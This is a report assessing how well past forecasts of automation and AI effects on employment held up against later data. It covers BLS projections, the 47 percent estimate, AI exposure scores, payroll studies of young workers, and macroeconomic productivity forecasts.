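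Michael Handel's 2022 article for BLS allows a similar check on a smaller set. It covers 27 occupations that widely cited works on automation had named as vulnerable to robots and AI. For 26 of them, it gives BLS's projection for 2008 to 2018, the outcome, and growth over the decade before. The table shows seven of the 26.

| Occupation | Growth, 1999–2009 | BLS projection, 2008–18 | Outcome, 2008–18 |
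|---|---|---|---|
| Personal financial advisors | +87% | +30% | +30% |
| Interpreters and translators | +193% | +22% | +49% |
| Freight and stock laborers | +5% | −1% | +28% |
| Customer service representatives | +23% | +18% | +32% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | −36% | +8% | −21% |
| Computer programmers | −30% | −3% | −41% |
| Telemarketers | −37% | −11% | −51% |
| All the named occupations together | +8.5% | +7.8% | +7.5% |

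Across the 26 occupations, BLS's projections were off by 14.7 percentage points on average, while extrapolating the previous decade's growth would have been off by 19.3. Nearly all of BLS's advantage comes from interpreters and translators, whose earlier boom was unlikely to continue. Without them, the average errors are 14.2 points for BLS and 14.3 for the trend. The trend got the direction right for 19 of the 26 occupations, compared with 16 for BLS.

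The comparison slightly favors the trend because it includes data from 2009, a year after the projections begin. The occupations are also not a fair sample, because commentators picked them expecting trouble there. Even so, the results agree with Massenkoff's. BLS did worst on occupations where it expected a long decline to slow sharply or reverse, such as programmers, telemarketers and reservation agents.

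For all the named occupations together, the projection was 0.3 points off, because errors as large as +28 points for freight laborers and −38 for programmers largely canceled. Some of that accuracy was luck, since BLS projected 10.1 percent growth for all US jobs and actual growth was 6.6 percent.

### Changes larger than forecast

Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, finds that BLS projections often get the direction right but understate changes in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. BLS expected retail sales employment to hold steady, but it fell after 2014. BLS also expected the long decline in secretarial and administrative jobs to level off, although nothing in the past pattern suggested this. Projections for health care were more accurate.

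Heppner's most extreme case is data scientists. BLS projected growth of 23 percent, and the occupation grew 553 percent. BLS got the direction right, but a university that planned its courses around the projection would have offered far too few places. In a score based on squared errors, this one miss would count as much as 2,809 equally weighted occupations that were each off by 10 percentage points.

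Heppner argues that early signs of demand for data scientists were already visible. He suggests that BLS could require a strong reason before departing from an established trend, publish ranges, and concentrate on the largest occupations. Ranges would have helped most with data scientists, because a trend that has barely begun is hard to extrapolate.

Forecasts for new occupations are also hard to score. Because the official list of occupations changed in 2010, BLS could not compare its 2004 to 2014 projections with outcomes for 81 of the 840 occupations. An evaluation that excludes occupations whose definitions changed may miss some of those that technology changed most.

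Large declines in occupational employment have been much rarer than the large changes projected in the press would suggest. Handel tracked 669 occupations from 1999 to 2018. About 15 percent of them, which held 9 percent of the jobs, shrank by a quarter or more per decade. About half of all jobs were in occupations that grew or shrank by no more than 10 percent per decade. Small occupations were much more likely to shrink steeply than large ones, so even a correct forecast of a collapse often concerned few workers.

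### Jobs that could move abroad

Some forecasters started from a technology instead of from past employment. In the 2000s the economist Alan Blinder asked which jobs people abroad could do and deliver over the internet. He ranked more than 800 occupations by how easily the work could move abroad and estimated that 22 to 29 percent of US jobs were offshorable or would become so within a decade or two.

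The economist Adam Ozimek revisited the estimate in 2019 in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*. Massenkoff and McCrory cite it to conclude that most of the vulnerable jobs had kept growing at a healthy rate a decade after the estimate.

Most of these occupations grew, so Blinder's figure would have been wrong about them if read as a forecast of job losses. But employers may have sent some work abroad while demand for the rest rose, and the occupations might have grown faster without offshoring. Occupational totals therefore can't measure offshoring, though they can refute a forecast of net losses.

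### The 47 percent estimate

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) is the best-known forecast of this kind. They and a group of machine learning researchers labeled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on those labels to estimate a probability of automation for 702 occupations. About 47 percent of US employment was in occupations with a probability above 70 percent, which Frey and Osborne called high risk.

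A team led by the economist Melanie Arntz repeated the exercise in 2016 using survey data on the tasks that individual workers do, and found only 9 percent of jobs at high risk. The gap comes mostly from classifying individual jobs instead of whole occupations. If 10,000 of the 100,000 workers in an occupation spend nearly all their time on tasks a machine could do, an occupation-level method may count all 100,000 jobs as at risk, while a worker-level method counts 10,000, even when both make the same assumptions about what the machine can do.

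*Being Automated or Not?* (2022) used detailed task and skill data to classify occupations and estimated the share at risk of automation at between 9 and about 50 percent. It also found automation risks above 50 percent for 76 percent of the occupations in which BLS expected the largest job losses by 2030. The two forecasts largely agree on these occupations, but both could still prove wrong.

Later employment figures are a better test. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* followed jobs in 21 countries from 2012. Employment grew in all of them, and it grew more in countries where more jobs had been at risk. Within countries, employment rose 6 percent in high-risk occupations and 18 percent in low-risk ones. The risk scores ranked the two groups correctly, but a forecast of net job losses would have been wrong. High-risk occupations may already have been growing more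 slowly before 2012, in which case past trends could have produced the same ranking.

Handel's 27 occupations give a less favorable result. Handel separated those that older software had already affected from ten that earlier computing had probably not affected, including truck drivers, janitors and fast food workers. The effects of robots and AI should be clearest in these ten. Their employment grew 13.9 percent from 2008 to 2018, about twice as fast as total employment. Employment in the occupations that older software had affected grew 2.7 percent, well below the 7.1 percent that BLS had projected.

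Handel also compared the 47 percent estimate with past rates of decline. An occupation that shrinks by a quarter each decade loses 44 percent of its jobs in 20 years, and only 15 percent of occupations had shrunk that fast. If the estimate meant actual job losses, the whole economy would have to shrink at least that fast. According to BLS, the number of US jobs instead grew from 150.9 million in 2008 to 170.3 million in 2025. Handel dates the forecast to 2010 through 2030, so nearly all of the loss would have to come in the last few years of that period.

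*Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment* (Handel, 2026) again compares the claim with BLS projections. Those projections are a weaker test than employment data, because BLS adjusts for new technology only cautiously. Frey and Osborne had argued that BLS projections lag behind technology, and for several occupations they were right. BLS projected that telemarketer jobs would decline by 11 percent from 2008 to 2018, but half of them disappeared.

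### Whether these were forecasts at all

Defenders of such estimates reply that the estimates describe technical feasibility and were never promises that jobs would disappear by a particular date. Blinder's paper supports this defense. It includes a rough date, but Blinder wrote that the estimate did not cover how many jobs would actually move. Frey and Osborne also described occupations as potentially automatable over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two", and did not estimate how many jobs machines would take.

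Handel's reading of 47 percent as a forecast decline in employment therefore goes further than what Frey and Osborne wrote. But they also compared their results with BLS's employment projections and suggested the projections were too slow to reflect new technology. That criticism makes sense only if feasible automation affects employment within the projection period.

The defense also makes the estimates less useful. If the 47 percent figure describes only what is feasible, with no firm date, then a growing economy can't refute it, but it also gives training colleges and budget offices no basis for planning. Its defenders would need to name the tasks they expect machines to be able to do, and by what year. Testers could then check the technology directly and use employment data to test separately what employers did with it.

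Geoffrey Hinton made a more specific forecast in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists. He expected AI to read scans better than radiologists within five years, or possibly ten. The ten-year period ended in 2026.

The present shortage of radiologists doesn't refute that prediction, which was about reading scans, but it is strong evidence against the advice about training, which was a forecast of employers' demand. A US radiologist trains for about nine years after college, so a student who took the advice in 2016 would otherwise have joined the profession around 2025, when employers needed more radiologists. The feasibility defense doesn't apply to this advice, because hospitals that still need radiologists have to keep training them, whatever the software can do.

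Estimates of feasibility can also become outdated. Months before ChatGPT's release, *Being Automated or Not?* estimated the automation risk for computer programmers and customer service representatives at below 50 percent. These two occupations now rank highest on Massenkoff and McCrory's measure of observed exposure, which counts tasks that people already use AI to do at work.

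## AI exposure scores tested against jobs data since 2022

The automation estimates of the 2010s predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Economists now mostly use scores that rate how much AI could affect an occupation's abilities or tasks, and they have more than three years of jobs data to test them with. Using such a score to predict where jobs will disappear assumes that it identifies the work people will do with AI, that a different rater would produce much the same score, and that employment will change most in the highest-scoring occupations. Researchers have tested all three assumptions.

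### How the main scores are built

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published an early AI exposure score in 2018 and a widely used version in 2021. They listed applications of AI, such as image recognition and translation, and asked people recruited online to judge how closely each one relates to human abilities such as written comprehension or manual dexterity. An occupation's score is an average over the abilities it requires, weighted by how much it relies on each. For example, suppose a job requires only written comprehension, which raters link to AI at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and manual dexterity, which they link at 0.1. If comprehension matters three times as much to the job, its score is (3 × 0.9 + 0.1)/4, or 0.7.

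In a 2019 paper, Michael Webb used patents instead of opinions to score occupations' exposure to AI. His program took verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose" and "disease", from the text of AI patents and looked for the same pairs in the US Department of Labor's descriptions of each occupation's tasks. An occupation scores high if inventors have patented AI for its tasks.

Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks directly, using a score called beta. A task gets 1 point if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, half a point if that would require extra software, and 0 otherwise. In the first version of their paper, *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), they told raters to think of the models then available through ChatGPT. They did not distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them.

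An occupation's beta is the average score of its tasks. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) lists the beta and number of tasks for each of 923 occupations. Food preparation workers have 31 tasks and a beta of 0.048, so their task scores add up to about 1.5 (31 × 0.048). Either one task scores 1 and another scores 0.5, or three tasks score 0.5 each, and the rest score 0. If tasks that need extra software scored 0 instead of 0.5, the beta would be 0.032 in the first case and zero in the second.

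Massenkoff and McCrory's observed exposure, which they developed at Anthropic, adds records of actual use. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, write out the calculation for a single task:

Observed exposure = (1 if Claude's records show enough use at work, otherwise 0) × (1 if beta is at least 0.5, otherwise 0) × automation factor

"Enough" means at least 100 observations, or about 0.0025 percent of Claude's traffic. The automation factor is 1 if Claude does the task by itself and 0.5 if it only assists a person. Massenkoff and McCrory then average the tasks, weighting each by its share of working time, which they asked Claude to estimate.

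The table works through an invented job at a clinic's front desk.

| Task | Share of time | Beta | Use of Claude at work | Observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft routine letters | 10% | 1 | Claude works alone | 1 |
| Summarize notes | 10% | 1 | Claude assists | 0.5 |
| Arrange prescription refills | 10% | 1 | Too rare to count | 0 |
| Update patient records | 30% | 0.5 | Too rare to count | 0 |
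| Greet and help patients | 40% | 0 | None | 0 |
| Simple average | | 0.70 | | 0.30 |
| Average weighted by time | | 0.45 | | 0.15 |

This receptionist's job is 70 percent exposed by a simple average of beta and 15 percent exposed by Massenkoff and McCrory's method. Weighting tasks by time accounts for nearly half of the difference, because the receptionist spends most of the day on tasks that AI can't do or can only do with extra software. Among real occupations, computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent, and data entry keyers have 67 percent. About 30 percent of US workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, have no observed exposure.

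### Whether scores predict what people use AI for

Anthropic reports that 97 percent of observed Claude use falls in tasks with a beta of 0.5 or 1, including 68 percent in tasks with a beta of 1. The ratings date from early 2023, so Eloundou and colleagues did well at identifying the tasks people would later use a language model for.

The 97 percent needs a baseline, though, because Claude's users do a lot of programming and beta rates 94 percent of the work in computer and mathematical occupations as feasible for a language model. If programmers had chosen tasks for Claude at random, about 94 percent of their use would still have fallen in tasks rated feasible. In occupations with few feasible tasks, such as construction and extraction, where the average beta is only 0.07, a match is better evidence that beta predicts use.

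Beta was a poor guide to the amount of use. Observed exposure in computer and mathematical occupations is 33 percent, about a third of the 94 percent that beta implies. Raters judged it feasible for AI to authorize drug refills and send prescription information to pharmacies, giving this task a beta of 1, but Anthropic has not seen Claude do this work. Legal constraints, missing software or the need for a person to check the result can delay use. Part of the gap may also come from counting only Claude. Mouchel and colleagues point out that legal professionals rely on specialized services, whose use doesn't appear in Anthropic's data.

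Observed exposure isn't an independent test of beta, because its formula assigns zero to every task with a beta of 0. Even if people began using Claude heavily for a task that the 2023 raters had ruled out, the task's observed exposure would stay at zero.

Mouchel and colleagues re-rated 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks with seven AI models, giving them recent news and research as evidence. The new ratings were better than the 2023 ratings at ranking tasks that people use Claude for above tasks that they don't. Some of that advantage came from a finer scale, since averages of seven ratings can take many more values than the 0, 0.5 and 1 used in 2023. Only 7.6 percent of the matched tasks had recorded use above Anthropic's threshold, so both sets of ratings cover far more work than people currently use Claude for.

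Mouchel and colleagues also found that giving half credit to tasks that need extra software has a large effect on who counts as exposed. The index they adjusted to match Claude use counts fewer exposed workers than Eloundou and colleagues do if those tasks get half credit, but more if they get none. No data can settle how much credit is right, because that depends on whether "exposed" should include work that AI could speed up only after someone builds the software.

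### Whether different raters produce the same scores

Many recent scores come from language models that rate tasks by Eloundou and colleagues' rules. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave the same tasks to three newer models. Average exposure was 3.6 times as high under one model as under another, and agreement on individual tasks was as low as 57 percent.

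Models can disagree about whether many tasks are exposed and still rank the tasks similarly. Suppose one model rates 15 percent of tasks as exposed and another rates 54 percent, including all of the first model's choices. They agree on only 61 percent of tasks, but only because the second model applies a lower threshold. A forecaster could then use either model to rank occupations, but could not confidently use either to count exposed workers.

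The choice of model used to rate exposure also changed conclusions about jobs. Yin and colleagues compared employment before and after ChatGPT in more and less exposed occupations and counties. The estimated effects on individual workers differed 2.4-fold in size depending on the model. At the county level, one model's ratings gave statistically significant job losses, while another's gave gains that were not significant. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the estimated losses depend on the choice of model than that exposure creates jobs.

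The disagreement was largest for supervisors and for occupations that mix mental and physical work. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, argue that breaking a job into separate tasks works worst for these occupations because they depend so much on judgment and relationships. On this view, newer models alone won't make their scores reliable. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that Yin and her coauthors also consider the method circular, because it uses AI to measure exposure to AI. They recommend that researchers always report results from several models.

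Scores built by different methods can agree for the wrong reason. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) compares three scores across 773 occupations with indices of the cognitive and manual ability each occupation requires.

| Score | Correlation with cognitive ability | Correlation with manual ability | Correlation with Felten and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | 0.85 | −0.91 | 1 |
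| Eloundou and colleagues | 0.70 | −0.83 | 0.86 |
| Webb | 0.13 | | 0.03 |

The first two scores agree closely, but Rai concludes that both largely measure how cognitive a job is. Occupations with higher scores pay more on average, but among occupations with similar cognitive content, those with higher scores pay less. Webb's patent measure doesn't have this problem, although Rai did not test whether it measures AI exposure correctly.

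If an AI exposure score mostly separates office work from manual work, any event that hurts office workers will look like an effect of AI. Such events since 2022 may include higher interest rates, the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology and the spread of remote work.

Combining exposure scores may help if they capture different things. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2023) tested scores published before ChatGPT on US unemployment insurance records from 2010 to 2020. The best single score explained 10.7 percent of the variation in workers' risk of claiming unemployment benefits, and all the scores together explained 29.1 percent. Adding all the scores to a model that already included education, skills, state and date raised the explained variation from 57.9 to 76.2 percent.

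The combined model also did well on data that Frank, Ahn and Moro had held back, but those data came from the same decade, and several of the scores were not published until late in it. A forecaster would have needed the right weights in advance. Combining scores also can't remove an error they share. BLS's categories draw on five scores, and if most of those scores partly measure cognitive work, the categories could still be wrong in the same direction.

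### The payroll study of young workers

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tested exposure against payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for companies with more than 26 million US workers. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They matched job titles to occupations and sorted the occupations into five groups by beta.

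Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15 percent in the data through July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported the gap in August 2025, and it has widened steadily since.

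The paper found no comparable gap for experienced workers. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10 percent. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample. A forecast of falling employment in the most exposed occupations would have been right for young workers but wrong for workers overall.

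Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than pushing more of them out. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell in both the most and least exposed groups. Base pay hardly changed with exposure, although ADP's figures leave out bonuses and stock, which matter most in highly paid occupations.

Using Anthropic's data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated occupations where people mainly have Claude do tasks for them from those where Claude mainly assists. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations with one standard deviation more automated use. Assistive use had no significant relationship with young people's employment and was associated with slightly faster growth among workers over 40. Employment of exposed young workers also fell most, by about 19 percent, in the states that use Claude most relative to the size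 of their workforce. Higher interest rates wouldn't obviously produce either pattern.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then checked whether other differences between occupations could explain the gap. The table gives employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth.

| What the estimate adjusts for | Gap in employment growth, in percentage points | Standard error |
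|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| How often the job allows working from home | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Adjusting for education cuts the estimate in half, and with all three adjustments it is no longer statistically significant. This is hard to interpret because at most 35 percent of workers hold a degree in every occupation in the least exposed group. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn in college, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. If graduates are struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the adjusted figure is closer to the truth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as a range and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

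ADP's customers are also larger than US employers in general, and more of their workers are in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, a large household survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the survey, where it was not statistically significant.

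The two sources agree in professional services, information and finance, where the gaps are 23 and 21 points. They disagree in education, health and public administration, where the most exposed young workers did slightly worse in the payroll data but much better in the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the 2024 survey may explain part of the discrepancy. A forecaster could use the payroll gap for office industries with some confidence, but applying it to all young Americans would probably overstate the gap.

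### Declines that began before ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues argue that unemployment risk in exposed occupations started rising too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. They used monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in each major occupational group was claiming benefits. In the most exposed groups, the risk began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and leveled off in the quarters after the release. If AI were driving unemployment, the risk should have risen further as more companies adopted AI.

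Frank and colleagues also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. People who graduated in 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier graduates to start in highly exposed jobs, and this shortfall was visible before ChatGPT's release. The shortfall was just as clear for highly paid jobs, which suggests a general weakening of the market for graduates. Recent graduates entering exposed jobs also appeared to have begun taking longer than their peers to find work, but this difference disappeared when Frank and colleagues followed every graduating class for the same number of months.

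Frank and colleagues suggest several causes that affected office workers at about the same time. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, technology companies were ending a hiring boom, and a tax change made software developers more expensive to employ. In their data, how exposed occupations fared relative to others closely followed the interest rate. Without accounting for interest rates, they found that exposed occupations did much worse after ChatGPT's release, but once they accounted for rates, exposure explained almost nothing more.

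In the payroll study, by contrast, adjusting for interest rates left the estimate unchanged. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a measure of each occupation's sensitivity to rates, estimated from pre-2020 data. They acknowledge that it mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Frank and colleagues instead allowed exposed occupations to respond directly to the current rate. But rates rose just as AI was spreading, which makes the two influences hard to separate.

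Later data support the payroll study on this point. Interest rates stabilized and then fell, but the gap for young workers kept widening through June 2026. The studies also cover different people. Someone who has never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so a large drop in entry-level hiring might not appear in Frank and colleagues' main data.

No release date cleanly separates a period with AI from one without it, which is a reason for caution about both studies. Companies may slow hiring because they expect AI to improve, and the technology has improved steadily instead of arriving all at once.

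### Studies that find little effect

Researchers can compare companies that adopted AI with similar ones that didn't, instead of relying on exposure scores. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) does this for Denmark. It links official records of pay and hours to a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers.

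Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot use had little effect on workers' earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and they could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. Early-career employment did decline in exposed occupations, much as it did in the United States, but the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

If AI were replacing young workers, the decline should be concentrated where employers use it most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that comparing employers by AI use has its own weaknesses, because companies that adopt AI may have been growing faster already, and companies that haven't may stop hiring juniors because they expect to adopt it. Humlum and Vestergaard's records also end in December 2024, but that explains only part of the difference, since the payroll gap for young workers was already about 13 points that year. Frank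 and colleagues cite an American study with a similar design that did find a relative decline in junior jobs from 2023 at companies that had advertised for generative AI specialists.

Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found in 2025 that the mix of occupations had been broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) adds that the mix was changing somewhat faster than in earlier periods, but the difference was not large. The researchers' measures of AI exposure had no clear relationship with employment or unemployment. An update in October 2026 again found no clear signal, as EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports.

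Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite several reports as finding no widespread job losses in exposed occupations, including Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag's 2025 report for the Economic Innovation Group. In a 2026 paper for the same group, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet suggested interest rates as a possible cause of the weakness in entry-level jobs.

Massenkoff and McCrory found that the unemployment gap between the 25 percent of workers with the highest observed exposure and workers with none had hardly changed since ChatGPT's release. They estimate that their method could detect an increase of about 1 percentage point, so it would have detected a rise in unemployment from 3 to 6 percent but could miss a small effect. They also found that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in the most exposed occupations was 14 percent lower than in 2022, though this result was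 barely statistically significant.

The latest test, Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), covers June to August 2026. New graduates' unemployment is usually highest in those months, so Fairlie and Wu expected any effect of AI to be easiest to see then. The graduates' unemployment rate did not rise significantly relative to earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking added almost 2 percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

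These findings can be consistent with the payroll study. The two most exposed groups of occupations held about 57 percent of young workers' jobs in November 2022. Young workers' employment in those groups then fell 11 percent, which reduced their total employment by about 6 percent. Growth in the less exposed occupations added back about 4 percent, so the total fell only about 2 percent. Exposed occupations could shrink without much unemployment if young people who would have become programmers or analysts took other jobs.

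*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that graduates from the college majors most exposed to AI started with employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower. Part of the drop came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. Forecasts of unemployment may therefore miss lost pay among young workers.

At least one study using household surveys found larger effects. Dominski and Lee's *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) used AI models to estimate how much of each task AI could do at five stages of its development, from early machine learning to agents that work independently. For customer service representatives, the estimate rose from about 50 percent with early chatbots to more than 80 percent with later models.

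Dominski and Lee then compared the winter of 2022–23 with that of 2024–25 and found lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours in more exposed occupations. They used the Current Population Survey, as did Massenkoff and McCrory, and Fairlie and Wu. The survey was not designed to represent single occupations, so the result can change with how researchers group workers.

### Agreement with official projections

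Massenkoff and McCrory also compared their scores with BLS's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. For every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, projected growth was 0.6 points lower. At that rate, projected growth over the decade would be about 4.5 points lower for an occupation as exposed as programming than for one with no exposure. Beta alone had no relationship with the projections.

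Anthropic's economists describe the match between their exposure measure and BLS's employment projections as some validation of the measure, but this compares one prediction with another. If both groups share a mistaken idea about which jobs AI threatens, their numbers will agree and both will be wrong. Actual employment figures for 2034 will provide a test. BLS's past projections have added little predictive value beyond simply extending earlier trends.

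### Whether scores made before 2023 predicted the age pattern

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other measures of exposure, including a 2018 score of how suitable tasks are for machine learning and the 2021 score by Felten and colleagues. Under every measure, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 10 to 13 percent in the most exposed group, while it grew in the least exposed groups. Forecasters could therefore have used these two scores before ChatGPT existed to rank occupations by the risk to young workers' employment.

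No score made before 2023 predicted that young workers would be affected and experienced ones would not, because the scores don't account for age. Accountants aged 23 and 55 have the same exposure. A forecaster with the 2018 score could have guessed that AI would replace new graduates' textbook knowledge and make experience more valuable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain the age difference this way, but they tested the explanation after seeing the data, and the part about textbook knowledge is not statistically significant once they adjust for education.

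Even without an AI score, a forecaster who expected young people to struggle in occupations with many college graduates would have captured about half of the gap. Webb's patent measure, which Rai found to be almost unrelated to cognitive work, would have been a more demanding test, but it was not among the five alternatives.

Extending the past trend gives another baseline, but its accuracy depends on the starting date. During the pandemic, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed, peaking around mid-2020. By November 2022 it had fallen back to its 2018–2019 level. A forecaster who extended that 28-month fall to June 2026 would have predicted a further drop of about 20 points, close to the actual drop of about 17. One who measured from 2018 would have found no trend and predicted no change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue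 that a correction to a pandemic boom should have stopped at the old level, so the continued fall needs another explanation. Candidates include AI, remote work and disrupted schooling.

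## Forecasts of productivity, growth and unemployment for whole economies

Young office workers hold a small share of all jobs, so even a large AI effect on them barely changes national totals. An AI effect is visible in GDP or unemployment only if it stands out from the effects of recessions, tax changes, immigration and everything else that affects the economy. The past errors of official forecasters show how large those other influences usually are.

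### The record before AI

CBO (2023) compared the economic forecasts it has published each winter since the 1970s with actual outcomes. The table shows the root mean square error, a measure of the typical miss, in percentage points.

| | CBO, two years ahead | CBO, five years ahead | Private forecasters, five years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in real output | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment rate | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

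CBO's growth forecasts were neither too high nor too low on average, but individual forecasts could be far off. In February 2023 CBO expected growth of 1.9 percent a year over the next five years, with a two-thirds chance that growth would be between 0.6 and 3.1 percent. After five years, the economy would be 3 percent larger at the bottom of that range and 16 percent larger at the top. CBO compares its forecasts with those of the White House and private forecasters, which tend to be wrong in the same years. The comparison shows how large the usual errors are, but not whether CBO's forecasts are more accurate than a simple trend.

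Changes in productivity growth caused some of the largest forecast errors. Average productivity growth tends to stay steady for long periods, so forecasters normally expect the recent average to continue. CBO identifies three occasions when it didn't. US labor productivity grew 2.8 percent a year for 25 years, about 1.5 percent a year from 1974, more than 3 percent a year for nearly a decade from 1997, and 1.4 percent a year from 2006 to 2022. Forecasters in the 1970s expected the old pace to return, so their growth forecasts were too high. In the late 1990s they underestimated productivity for several years, so they forecast too little growth and too much inflation.

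Even with today's revised data, a statistical model would have struggled to spot the 1990s acceleration in productivity early. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a model to estimate the probability that the economy is in a period of fast productivity growth. With data only through 1997, that probability was rising but not conclusive. Forecasters at the time had less accurate figures, which statisticians had not yet revised.

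Alan Greenspan is the best-known exception. Gulf Times' *The Fed is fixated on AI* reports that, while he chaired the Federal Reserve, he expected innovation to allow faster growth without inflation and used that argument to keep interest rates down. He was right, but one correct forecast is weak evidence that anyone can predict such shifts reliably.

The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which makes the official forecasts for the British budget, made the opposite mistake through most of the 2010s. It expected productivity growth to recover to about 2 percent a year, but growth stayed well below that. In November 2025 the OBR cut its medium-term forecast from 1.3 to 1 percent. That 0.3-point cut is three times as large as the 0.1 point a year that CBO now adds for AI.

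Statisticians also revise past growth figures when they change their methods. According to CBO, in 1999 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis began to count business spending on software as investment and adopted new price indexes. Largely because of these changes, its estimate of annual growth from 1992 to 1998 rose by 0.4 percentage points. A similar decision about spending on AI could change measured growth by more than many economists expect AI itself to change it.

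### Forecasts of AI's effect since 2023

Most published forecasts of AI's effect on growth are smaller than CBO's typical five-year forecast error of 1.1 percentage points. The table divides each forecast by that error. The comparison is rough because the forecasts are for productivity and the error is for total output.

| Forecast | Added yearly growth, in percentage points | Share of CBO's typical miss |
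|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | At most 0.07 (TFP) | 6% |
| CBO, 2026 | 0.1 (TFP) | 9% |
| Most private-sector economists | 0.1 to 0.3 (labor productivity) | 9–27% |
| OECD economists, 2024 | 0.25 to 0.6 (TFP) | 23–55% |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | 1.0 to 1.2 (labor productivity) | 91–109% |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | About 1.5 (labor productivity) | 136% |

The private-sector range and Anthropic's figure come from an analysis by the bank BMO, which notes that Anthropic had lowered its estimate and has an interest in optimistic forecasts.

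All six forecasts cover about ten years, and none has reached its end date. Goldman Sachs's ten years begin only once AI adoption is widespread. The Census Bureau found that about a fifth of US firms used AI in May 2026, so the period may not have started. No productivity figure published in the 2020s can therefore clearly refute the forecast. Acemoglu's forecast has a start date, but it concludes that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" from AI (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*). If Acemoglu is right, the gain will be too small for national data ever to confirm its size.

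Forecasts of mass unemployment are easier to check because the changes they predict are so large. In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. That period runs from May 2026 to May 2030.

### Productivity in 2025 and 2026

US labor productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to the first official estimate. Output per hour rose about 1.2 percent in those three months, and the annual rate shows how much it would grow if that pace continued for a year. Economists had forecast an annual rate of 3.0 percent for a quarter that had ended more than three months earlier.

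U.S. productivity grew faster in the third quarter of 2025 than over the year ending that quarter, when it rose 1.9 percent, according to Fleming's *U.S. Productivity Growth Rebounds in 2025 Third Quarter*. In the first half of 2025, it had grown at an annual rate of only 0.3 percent, as companies' rush to import goods before new tariffs took effect distorted measured output.

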